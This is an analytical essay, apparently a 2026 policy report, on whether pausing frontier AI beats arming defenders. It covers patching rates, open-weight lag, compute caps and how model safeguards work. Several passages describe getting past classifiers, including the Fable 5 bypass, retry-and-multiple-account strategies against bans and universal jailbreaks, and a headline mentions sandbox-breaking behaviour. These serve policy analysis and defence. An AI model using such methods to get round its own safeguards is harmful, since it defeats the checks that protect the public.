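If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, they never reach the later stage in which they gain the advantage. Better models then keep increasing the number of exploitable flaws, because attackers can use every flaw they find while defenders fix only some.

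Systems that nobody maintains have the same effect. If 20 of the 100 flaws are in abandoned software, nobody will fix them however good the tools get, and the results match the column for 80 per cent. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to turn to these systems. Skilled hackers are scarce, so until now they have concentrated on valuable targets or widely used software. An agent can try thousands of obscure systems at almost no extra cost, so the attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. The attacker can then move from a neglected device to the more important systems connected to it.

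Fixing a flaw also takes two steps, because the maker has to write a patch and then every user has to install it. A published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find where the flaw was. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's threat report raced to exploit flaws before victims installed the patches.

A more basic limitation of the model is that it counts flaws, not harm. A single flaw at a power company could do more harm than hundreds in a photo editor. The model also leaves out stolen passwords and phishing, which many of the attacks that Anthropic disrupted relied on. Still, Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches found that exploiting flaws had become the most common way for attackers to get in, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

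### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to put defenders first when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not pause development, but it withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

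By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, meaning those of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these in its most important systems, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real and 62.4 per cent as both real and serious. At that rate, Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

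Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. For vulnerabilities of all severities, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count at the time as 97 patched out of 1,596 reported across 281 projects, or 6 per cent.

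Anthropic gave fair reasons for the low figures. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time had yet to pass. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic conceded that the project was adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to report more slowly.

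On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards fixing them. The company expected many rivals to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months.

The 90-day window no longer explains much of the shortfall. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public ledger after nearly five months. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Taking out the withdrawn, duplicate and unreported entries leaves about 2,300 vulnerabilities,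 so maintainers had fixed 9 to 18 per cent, depending on which count is right.

Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Where the ledger has ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one. This weakens Anthropic's headline numbers, but it also means the backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than it looks. Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it is normal practice, but that does not excuse Anthropic's inconsistent totals.

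Companies that own their code did much better than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies repairing their own software without having to go through an outside maintainer. In May, Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 serious flaws its partners had fixed. That figure would be the best single test of whether early access works.

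Even a successful head start for defenders ends if attackers get hold of the restricted model. Anthropic's threat report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

### Have attacks increased?

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has not risen sharply so far in 2026, as it should have if better models mainly helped attackers. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the number of newly published vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent in the first half of the year over the previous six months, but the number known to be exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Garrity concludes that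 the danger is real but overhyped.

Microsoft's monthly updates show a similar pattern. Brinqa, a security company, counts 167 patched vulnerabilities in the first monthly release after the Glasswing announcement and 966 in September. In both months, attackers were exploiting no more than two of the vulnerabilities before Microsoft released the fixes.

However, there is also evidence that attackers are getting faster. Among exploited vulnerabilities, Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose from 8 to 40 per cent in the second quarter, outpacing the usual patching schedule. Rapid7's percentages are hard to compare with Garrity's counts, and both companies have a commercial interest in people worrying about vulnerabilities.

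Even a flat trend would not prove that the models are harmless. Evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public. The strongest models were also restricted for much of this period, which may partly explain a flat trend. These figures also count flaws, so they would not reflect an attacker using AI to exploit one old flaw against a thousand victims.

Users' slowness in installing patches is better documented. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already under attack. CyberScoop reports that the organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Both changes happened before Mythos Preview existed. Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys supplied over a billion repair records for the analysis, describes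 defenders in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* as working harder than ever and still falling behind.

### Why biology needs a longer head start

Once someone has written a software patch, copying it costs almost nothing, and the model that found the flaw can often help write the fix. A vaccine, by contrast, has to be designed, tested and manufactured before it reaches people, so protecting them during an outbreak takes longer than patching software.

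Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) after the US government briefly banned access to Mythos in June. They think Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks of early access might have been all that defenders of important software needed. Against a biological threat, governments would need vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, which they cannot build in the weeks between a model's completion and its release. The Glasswing figures suggest that a few weeks is optimistic even for software when volunteers have to do the repairs. But the contrast with biology holds, since a company that controls its own code can fix it in days.

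Early access to frontier models therefore helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A health agency that studied a dangerous model before its release might learn which threats to prepare for, but it would still need years to prepare, so a short delay in release would also help less. A long pause could do more if governments used the time to build defences, though they could also start building them now.

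### Slow down or arm the defenders?

The case for slowing down is that software flaws are now being found faster than maintainers can fix them. Each new model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, so new reports arrive before maintainers have dealt with the old ones. A pause would give them time to fix the flaws that current models can find before the next model finds more.

If Anthropic's higher count is right, open-source maintainers fixed 421 of its findings in five months, or about 84 a month. Even if all of those were among the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected in May, fixing the rest at the same pace would take almost three and a half years. A one-year pause would therefore be too short to fix them all unless repairs sped up, and money for maintainers could help with that with or without a pause.

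People who want defenders to have the best models point out that these models find the flaws and, increasingly, write the patches. Zhuo and colleagues think that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that safeguards on models cannot stop attackers who run their own models. They want defenders to build powerful hacking agents, keep them inside monitored test environments, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, likewise ask for tools that favour defenders and for faster patching. They also warn that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent.

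To compare the two policies in the model with 100 flaws, suppose that today's AI lets each side find 50 flaws and the next generation would let each find 90. A pause keeps both sides at 50, while early access lets defenders reach 90 some time before attackers do.

If defenders fix only 20 per cent of the flaws they find, a pause leaves 45 exploitable flaws. Early access leaves 41 during the head start but 74 once attackers catch up, so the pause is better in the long run. If defenders fix 80 per cent, the pause leaves 30, while early access is better at both stages, leaving 14 during the head start and 25 after it. The two policies break even in the long run when defenders fix about 70 per cent. These numbers depend on the invented starting point. The break-even point would be higher if attackers and defenders tended to find the same flaws, because that overlap would reduce exploitable flaws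 more under a pause than after early access. But the comparison shows why the dispute is largely about whether defenders fix the flaws they find.

The relevant measure is the share of flaws for which users install a fix before an attacker finds the same flaw, but nobody publishes it. The nearest figures, 9 to 18 per cent for the open-source part of Glasswing and 26 per cent in Verizon's survey, are far below 70 per cent and appear to favour slowing down. Both probably understate how well defenders can do, because the first mostly reflects the work of overworked volunteers and the second dates from before defenders had Mythos. Firefox and the 2,100 patches by Anthropic's customers suggest that well-funded software owners can do much better.

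Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many serious flaws its partners have found, how many of those they have fixed, and how quickly their users installed the updates. A second team could search the same code with a different model to see how many of the same flaws it finds. If the share of flaws fixed rose with each generation of models, including at hospitals, water companies and volunteer projects, cyberattacks would be little reason to slow development. If that share kept falling even after governments and companies had paid for more repair work, the argument for a pause would be much stronger.

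For now, the evidence supports withholding the strongest models from the public while defenders use them, and spending much more on repairs. It does not yet show that a general pause would work better. This judgment assumes that withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers long enough to matter.

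## Would a pause at the frontier stop dangerous capabilities from spreading?

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until someone else builds an equivalent and lets anyone use it. Pausing training has the same weakness if some developers continue. The fourth premise of the argument for a pause is that a pause would lower total risk, not merely postpone it. Whether this is true depends on how quickly other developers catch up and what defenders do in the meantime.

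### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the best models of the day, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. A pause acts on the frontier, but preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because a model that can give that help is just as dangerous when it is two years out of date.

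A given level of ability gets cheaper to reach as chips and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford a given level of performance over time, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and smaller developers reach it after the leaders have moved on.

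This gives the leaders some warning of what attackers will soon have, and better tools to defend against it. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that better tools are always enough, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The leaders also may not be the first to develop specialised biological models. The protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

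### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers can download open-weight models, so the most useful measure of how long a capability stays out of their reach is the time these models take to match the best closed ones (the open-weight lag).

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, then measures how long ago the best closed model was no better than the current best open one, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot tune them for, and because closed developers do not always release their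 best models.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, and when DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI asked again.

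CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, using its own index of cyber skills. The methods differ, so these results do not show whether the gap is closing or widening. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so with a lag of six or seven months an open equivalent would appear in October or November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

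Open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What a twelve-month pause would delay

Suppose a one-year pause begins today. Without it, the leading companies would reach some dangerous capability in month 6, and an open-weight model would match them in month 12. The table shows when each would reach it under different kinds of pause, assuming that the leading companies and open-weight developers normally progress at the same speed.

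| Policy | Leaders reach it | Open model reaches it | Leaders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Worldwide, and everyone stops where they are | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Worldwide, but followers may catch up with today's frontier | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Leaders only, and followers keep up their pace | Month 18 | Month 12 | None |
| Leaders only, and followers go at half pace once they catch up | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
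| Leaders only, and followers can only copy | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |

A worldwide pause that begins before the capability exists delays everyone by a year. But if the agreement bans only models better than today's best, open developers can use that year to catch up. The open model then arrives six months late instead of twelve, and the leaders lose their head start.

If only the leading developers pause, the capability still appears in an open model in month 12. However long the pause lasts, it delays the capability's first appearance by at most the followers' lag, which is six months in this example. Attackers who were waiting for an open model are not delayed at all. Defenders are worse off, because they lose the six months in which they could have learned from a closed model what was coming.

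If the leaders already have the capability when the pause begins, pausing does not delay its spread, because followers need another six months to match it either way. By then, the paused leaders would have only models equal to the attackers' to use in defence, whereas if they had carried on, their models would be six months ahead. A pause could still stop later and worse capabilities.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would avoid some of these problems, because its cap on computing power applies to all developers, including those well behind the frontier. That makes it much broader than a pause at the frontier. It would also work only as long as the capability needs more computing power than the cap allows.

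### How long would a worldwide cap hold?

If training a model with some capability takes C operations today, and training methods become g times more efficient each year, then training a model with the same capability would take C / g^t operations after t years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 / 3^2).

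Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The next table applies these rates to Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 operations.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
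|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

The same cap could last four years by one estimate and about thirteen months by another. Governments could keep lowering it, but *The Closing Window* points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, controlling computing power would probably be hopeless.

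The estimates vary partly because progress is hard to measure directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated capability gains among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, and its results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, a sixteenfold difference. The paper also warns that a careless version of its method could produce an annual improvement of about 244 million times (5^12).

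A long pause might slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that pattern continues, stopping developers from building larger models would also reduce the measured efficiency gains, and small developers would benefit less from new discoveries. A worldwide cap would then fail more slowly than the past rate of progress suggests. This is an extrapolation, however, and researchers could still look for methods that help small training runs.

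### Do followers need the leaders?

A pause by the leading companies alone would be far more effective if other companies could advance only by copying them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power try to keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train their own models on the leaders' outputs (distillation).

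A rough calculation suggests that followers benefit a lot from copying leaders' models. If efficiency tripled each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to match its model through efficiency gains alone. The observed lag is four to seven months. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, the wait would fall to about 10 months. But if efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, those gains alone would close the gap in about 7 months, so the short lag does not prove that followers depend on copying.

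Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Its evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training. Distillation also works less well in small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of hard science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

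Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models, argues that distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers, is not the major factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more training by trial and error on practice tasks. Distillation does not supply those tasks or the systems to run them at scale. But Chinese companies may depend on American ones in another way, by buying some of the same tasks as their American rivals from American data companies.

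Interconnects also attributes much of the short lag to release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic test finished models for months, while Z.ai probably takes days, so the leaders are further ahead internally than their public models suggest. This slightly helps the case for a pause by the leaders. The delay in the worked example depends on when they first have a capability, not when they start selling it, so it could be some months longer than the published lag.

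Followers also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals produced their own within months. Once competitors know that something works, they know where to spend their effort, even if the method is secret. The leaders already publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

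Followers would therefore probably slow down without leaders to copy, but would not stop. DeepSeek has developed important training methods of its own, and Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company, spend more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The half-pace row in the first table seems a better guess than either extreme, though nobody has measured how fast these companies would progress alone. At half pace, a year-long pause by the leaders would delay the open model by six months. If distillation is the main worry, withholding the strongest models from the general public would deny followers the outputs they train on without halting development.

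Theft of a model's weights could remove the lag for whoever has the stolen copy. During a pause, companies would produce no new weights to steal and would have time to protect the ones they have. But a pause would not recover a model that has already been stolen.

### Can governments deny access to rogue actors?

Toner's article responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive. As Toner describes their position, governments should keep catastrophically dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely, as they try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks.

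Toner agrees that attackers will try to use such models, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks lasting nonproliferation would fail. She compares AI to uranium in an imagined world where the amount needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Enforcing nonproliferation of AI would likewise have to become steadily more invasive, even as it became less effective.

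A reasonable reply is that a terrorist group cannot train a frontier model today, so it needs a company to publish one or leave one unprotected. Only a handful of companies are in a position to do that, and persuading them to withhold the most dangerous weights is far easier than finding everyone who might misuse them. Some developers are already hesitant to publish weights. Meta kept its recent flagship models closed, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

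But the number of potential developers grows as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. Combined with threefold yearly efficiency gains, that makes a given capability 18 times cheaper to train every two years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. At these rates, an equally capable model would cost about $5.6 million after two years and $300,000 after four. Governments might persuade five companies in two countries to withhold a capability, but they could hardly persuade every group with $300,000. Agreement is difficult even now. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

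Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach is therefore more convincing for the next few years than as a permanent solution. Toner favours limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and says many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want only a delay of a year or two. She suspects that some of them emphasise terrorists because they worry more about an AI takeover but think it sounds wacky. She does not have the same confidence that adaptation would work against a takeover, but anyone who assumes that models are obedient has already set that danger aside.

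### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, to prepare. In her account, the buffer starts once people can clearly forecast a capability that attackers will gain, which may be before any model has it. She thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them.

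For cybersecurity, her suggestions include helping power and water companies rework their defences, building the best models into widely used security software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

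A delay reduces risk only if defensive work starts before the capability spreads. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, work starts when the buffer begins, and the buffer lasts 6 months. People are then exposed for 18 months. A pause that delayed the open model by a year would cut that to 6 months.

Toner points out that a better forecast also lengthens the buffer. In the example, starting work on defences a year earlier cuts the exposure from 18 months to 6, as much as a year's delay does, without requiring any company to stop training. But the forecast has to be clear enough for governments to act on, and some defences need more than a forecast. A factory for protective masks can start work without a new AI model, but Mozilla needed Mythos Preview to find the 271 flaws in Firefox, so a pause would have postponed those repairs too.

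The spread of capable models also helps some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That difference in speed is the best argument for a longer buffer, but the extra time would help the hospital only if it used it to improve its defences.

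Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or if defences prove too hard to build in time. Four to seven months is enough to fix a well-maintained browser, but not to develop and manufacture a vaccine. A pause could give defenders more time if it held back open-weight developers as well as the leaders, and if governments had already started building the defences.

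## Can safeguards and access controls on the models do the work of a pause?

A company can release a model on time and still try to keep its dangerous abilities from attackers by controlling which requests it answers and from whom. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strict limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations with some of those limits lifted. The third premise of the argument for a pause is that targeted measures will not contain the danger. If controls like these work well enough, that premise is false for models that companies keep on their own servers.

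### How each safeguard works

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests with the replies they want, and then rewarding replies that follow their rules. This safeguard is stronger if we assume that models are obedient. An obedient model whose developer has told it not to help with weapons will not knowingly help, however hard a user pushes, though a convincing lie can still fool it. The Frontier Model Forum, in a survey of safeguards against biological misuse, adds that refusal training changes a model's behavior without removing its capabilities.

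The classifiers that screen requests and answers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model. When one of Fable 5's classifiers detects something dangerous, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. A classifier can catch a request that has fooled the main model, and the developer can retrain the classifier without retraining the main model.

A classifier may miss a harmful project if each request looks innocent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that this is a particular problem in biology. Developers therefore also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time, which requires keeping records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

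Under vetted access, developers relax the safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In a 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it considered whether an organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept its information secure. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and also considers their biosafety controls. Vetting can fail if an attacker steals an identity or already works at an approved laboratory.

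These safeguards don't help if a thief copies the weights and runs the model on his own machines. OpenAI says it restricts access to its weights, controls what data can leave its network, watches for theft, and runs a programme to counter insider threats. Outsiders can do little to verify these claims. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies failed to reach Anthropic's unreleased model, but a state intelligence service would be much harder to keep out.

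Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as detailed methods for altering pathogens, from the data before training a model. But much of the same knowledge helps people make vaccines, and a model may use harmless texts to work out some of what was removed. Trying to make a finished model forget the material, known as "unlearning", is less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort.

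### One model, two levels of access

According to Anthropic's system card for both models, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. An attacker who cannot get past the classifiers therefore has roughly the older model's capabilities, as he would under a pause, while everyone else can use the new model for most purposes.

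Older models need good safeguards too, because they can be nearly as capable as the newest. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November version, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of a set of known software flaws. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Someone who got past the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would have most of that ability without access to Mythos.

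Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless requests on purpose. Many requests fall between plainly harmless and plainly dangerous, and could be either. If a classifier were set to block only the dangerous ones, any request it wrongly let through would be dangerous. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A user who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material in that band. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than at any earlier launch.

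A few days after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It issued an export order that led Anthropic to take the model offline until 1 July. With the researchers' method, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argues that the method breached only the safety margin, because every model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. It trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

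### What the margin costs users

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but for biologists they had much the same effect as delaying the model's release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

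The classifiers lowered Fable 5's benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, which moved it from second place to 94th. If the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, the classifiers blocked about two in five. The loss was slight on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, and 22.0 per cent when the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 were included.

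Anthropic has since cut interruptions several times. In August it reduced biology interruptions by about 85 per cent, mostly for everyday health and classroom questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, promised programmers around 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cut interruptions further, by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Compounding the cuts would leave cybersecurity interruptions at about 16 per cent of their earlier level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology interruptions at 9 per cent (0.15 × 0.6). These totals are rough, since Anthropic did not measure the same products each time.

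These figures from Anthropic's announcements show only the fall in interruptions, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Part of the fall came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic says the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but a narrower margin leaves less room for mistakes. Outside measurements also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the model with harmless exam questions, cautions that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

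Professional biologists still bear most of the burden. Fable sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model. Even senior scientists whose status Anthropic had verified for a discounted research plan had to use Opus models for biology and chemistry. They needed separate approval for Mythos, which in September was open only to American organisations. But a pause would have been no better for these scientists, because nobody would have had the new model.

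### How well the safeguards have held up

Some participants in an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour instead of a single answer. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. That test is fairly easy to pass, because a real attacker can keep the conversation going. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan, and reports no jailbreak of critical severity.

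CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards before and after the June repair, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this finding, like the other results, comes from Anthropic's own account. The company has an incentive to present its product as safe, and the testers' full reports would be better evidence. Still, the results are clearly better than those of the 2025 models, which did little to hinder the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

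Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely immune to jailbreaks. It says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

### When blocking 99 per cent is enough

Suppose that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent of the last. An attacker who can retry without consequence has this chance of at least one success in n attempts:

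1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt to bypass a safeguard has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 459. A patient attacker, or a program that retries automatically, would almost certainly succeed.

Now suppose that every blocked attempt carries a chance d that the developer bans the account. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, leads to a ban with probability 0.99 × d, or changes nothing. The chance of a success before the ban is then:

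0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × d)

If d is 20 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to about 5 per cent, even though the classifier is no better. But this holds only if the ban keeps him out. The table shows his chance of at least one success if he can open new accounts.

| Chance of a ban after each blocked attempt | One account | Ten accounts | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |
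| 20% | 5% | 39% | 91% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% | 43% |

Real attackers come back. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists returned within days of Anthropic's ban, and the French-speaking activist used other people's stolen credentials. Checking identities makes new accounts harder to get, so it may help as much as a better classifier.

One success is seldom enough for an attack, however. With a 20 per cent chance of a ban, an attacker who needs ten separate answers and has to get past the classifier each time would go through about 200 accounts on average. If the first success is a universal jailbreak that keeps working, the attacker would need about 21. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks, which they need to fix quickly, than about single lapses.

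The developer also can't simply ban every account that looks suspicious. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and monitoring flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Monitoring would then flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Someone has to review those accounts before banning them, and a wide safety margin increases the number to review.

Safeguards on the models can replace a pause more easily for ordinary cybercrime than for biological weapons. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse a model, and 990 of them never get the help they want. If the other ten run ransomware gangs of average size, the safeguards have prevented about 99 per cent of the extra damage, and a pause would prevent little more. If the ten want to start a pandemic, that may be far too many, unless they fail at a later stage such as getting the materials.

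### Safeguards on open weights

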